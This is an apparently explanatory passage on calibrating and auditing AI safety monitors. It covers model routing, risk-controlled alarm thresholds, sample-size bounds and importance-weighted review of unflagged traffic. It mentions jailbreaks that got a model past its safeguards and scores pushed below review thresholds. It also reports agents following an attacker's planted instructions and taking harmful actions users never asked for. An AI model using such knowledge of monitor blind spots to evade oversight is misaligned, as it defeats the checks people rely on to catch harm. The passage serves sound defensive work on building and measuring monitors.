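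But routing prevents harm only if the weaker model is less able to help. Amazon researchers reported that they had got Fable 5 to find a number of software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 and several other models could find the same ones. For requests like these, $e$ in the cost rule is close to zero, and routing them prevents almost no harm directly.

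Anthropic sets the threshold low enough to catch many requests that are probably harmless, because the score can be wrong, especially under attack. It calls this a safety margin. With the margin, a jailbreak that lowers the score a little gets the attacker only a probably harmless answer. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

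The margin should grow with the served model's abilities, because a miss then does more harm. Anthropic's classifiers follow this pattern. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5. Users can also turn off automatic model switching. Anthropic's help pages say that a blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the request or choose a weaker model. This gives honest users more control, but makes it a little easier for an attacker to test where the threshold is.

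### Setting a threshold by risk control

The cost rule needs calibrated probabilities. Risk control removes this requirement by choosing the threshold directly from labelled examples so that an error rate stays below a limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies risk control to monitors that check a reply or conversation as it grows. The monitor reads the probability of "safe" at each step and raises an alarm the first time that probability falls below a threshold $\lambda$. A safe conversation counts as one false alarm if an alarm is raised at any step, so the method accounts for repeated checks.

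To limit false alarms to a share $\varepsilon$, the operator runs the monitor on $n$ safe examples and picks the highest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n\,\hat{R}(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

$\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of the safe examples that set off an alarm. The extra 1 counts the next unseen case as if it were a false alarm. With 99 safe examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may produce at most four false alarms, since (4 + 1)/100 is 0.05.

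This keeps the false positive rate below the limit on average over the sets of examples the operator might have drawn, but an unlucky set can still give a threshold that flags too much safe traffic. A stricter version keeps the rate below the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and requires more data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* derives the minimum number of examples for a closely related method. The most cautious threshold is the most suspicious score among $m$ safe examples. Its false positive rate exceeds the limit $\alpha$ only if all $m$ examples come from the least suspicious $1-\alpha$ of safe traffic, which happens with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To get this probability below 5%, the operator needs at least 59 independent safe examples for a 5% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit.

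The method works with badly calibrated scores because it uses only their order. It also keeps working if harmful requests become rarer, since the false positive rate depends only on safe ones. But the safe examples used to set the threshold must come from the same distribution as the safe traffic being monitored. In one test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, with agents that had read an attacker's instructions, a threshold set for at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7%. The paper calculates that a gap this large would have a probability of about 0.2% if the cases used to set the threshold and those used to test it came from the same distribution.

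A limit on false alarms also does not guarantee detection. On another measure in that test, a probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at its 5% threshold. Schirmer and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they used Llama Guard's probability for the label token "safe" to score conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave. False alarms stayed within the limit, but the share of harmful conversations caught levelled off below 80%. A verifier trained for its own dataset caught nearly everything in that dataset.

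Another test used the signal that takes the least compute, the served model's confidence in its own words, to detect wrong maths solutions by Mistral 7B. When about 30% of correct solutions were flagged, this signal flagged around half of the wrong ones, while a separate checking model flagged more than 90%. The signal came from the probabilities of ordinary words in a solution, not of decision tokens, so the result is only a loose guide to how well a refusal score would work.

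The operator can instead set the limit on misses by running the same procedure on harmful examples. This is harder in practice because real harmful requests are scarce, and attackers change them, so the examples soon stop resembling the traffic. Either way, the operator has to choose the limit by weighing the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms.

### Auditing low-scoring cases

In the earlier example, an operator who reviewed only the flagged requests would find 430 harmful ones and learn nothing about the 570 harmful ones that weren't flagged. Anthropic's August comparison has the same limit. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't show how often such actions occurred in unflagged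 sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

To measure misses, the operator has to review some low-scoring cases at random. It doesn't have to review all cases at the same rate, as long as every case has some chance of selection and the system records that chance. If case $i$ had a probability $q_i$ of being reviewed, each harmful case the reviewers find stands for $1/q_i$ cases. The estimated number of harmful cases is

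$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{q_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. This is right on average, because a harmful case adds $1/q_i$ with probability $q_i$, which comes to exactly one. Dividing $\hat{H}$ by the total number of cases gives the rate of harm.

In the example, the operator reviews all 10,420 flagged requests and a random 1% of the rest, about 9,900. Suppose the reviewers find 430 harmful requests among the flagged ones and six in the random sample. Each of those six represents 100 requests, so the estimated total is 430 + 6 × 100, or 1,030, close to the true 1,000. By this estimate, the monitor missed 58% of harmful requests. Without the weighting, the reviewers would have counted 436 harmful requests among about 20,300 and put the rate of harm at 2.1%, more than 20 times too high.

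An estimate based on six cases is imprecise, with a standard error of about 240. For the same number of reviews, the operator can reduce this error by sampling riskier cases more often. The error is smallest when the review probability $q_i$ is proportional to the square root of the probability of harm. Suppose that 450 of the 570 missed requests are among the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones. Reviewing 3.9% of that group and 0.67% of the rest takes the same number of reviews and lowers the standard error to about 170. A score that is only roughly calibrated still helps, because a poor choice of $q_i$ makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

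The estimate misses harmful requests that have no chance of being sampled for review. If the system never reviews requests that score below 0.0001, a jailbreak that pushes the score below that value also removes the request from the estimate. Very small sampling probabilities make the estimate jump. If the system reviews one in 10,000 of the lowest-scoring requests, each harmful one it finds adds 10,000 to the estimated total. A minimum review rate for all traffic limits these jumps.

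Reviewers' mistakes get the same weights. If they wrongly mark one harmless request in a thousand as harmful, they will make about ten such mistakes in the 1% sample. Each counts as 100, so together they add about 1,000 to the estimate and double it. A second reviewer should therefore check every low-scoring case marked harmful, which is little work because there are few of them.

The system also has to keep cases long enough to review them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' storage of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to find attacks spread over many requests and partly to identify false alarms. After discovering a new kind of attack, an operator can draw a random sample of the stored traffic and estimate how often the monitor had missed it.
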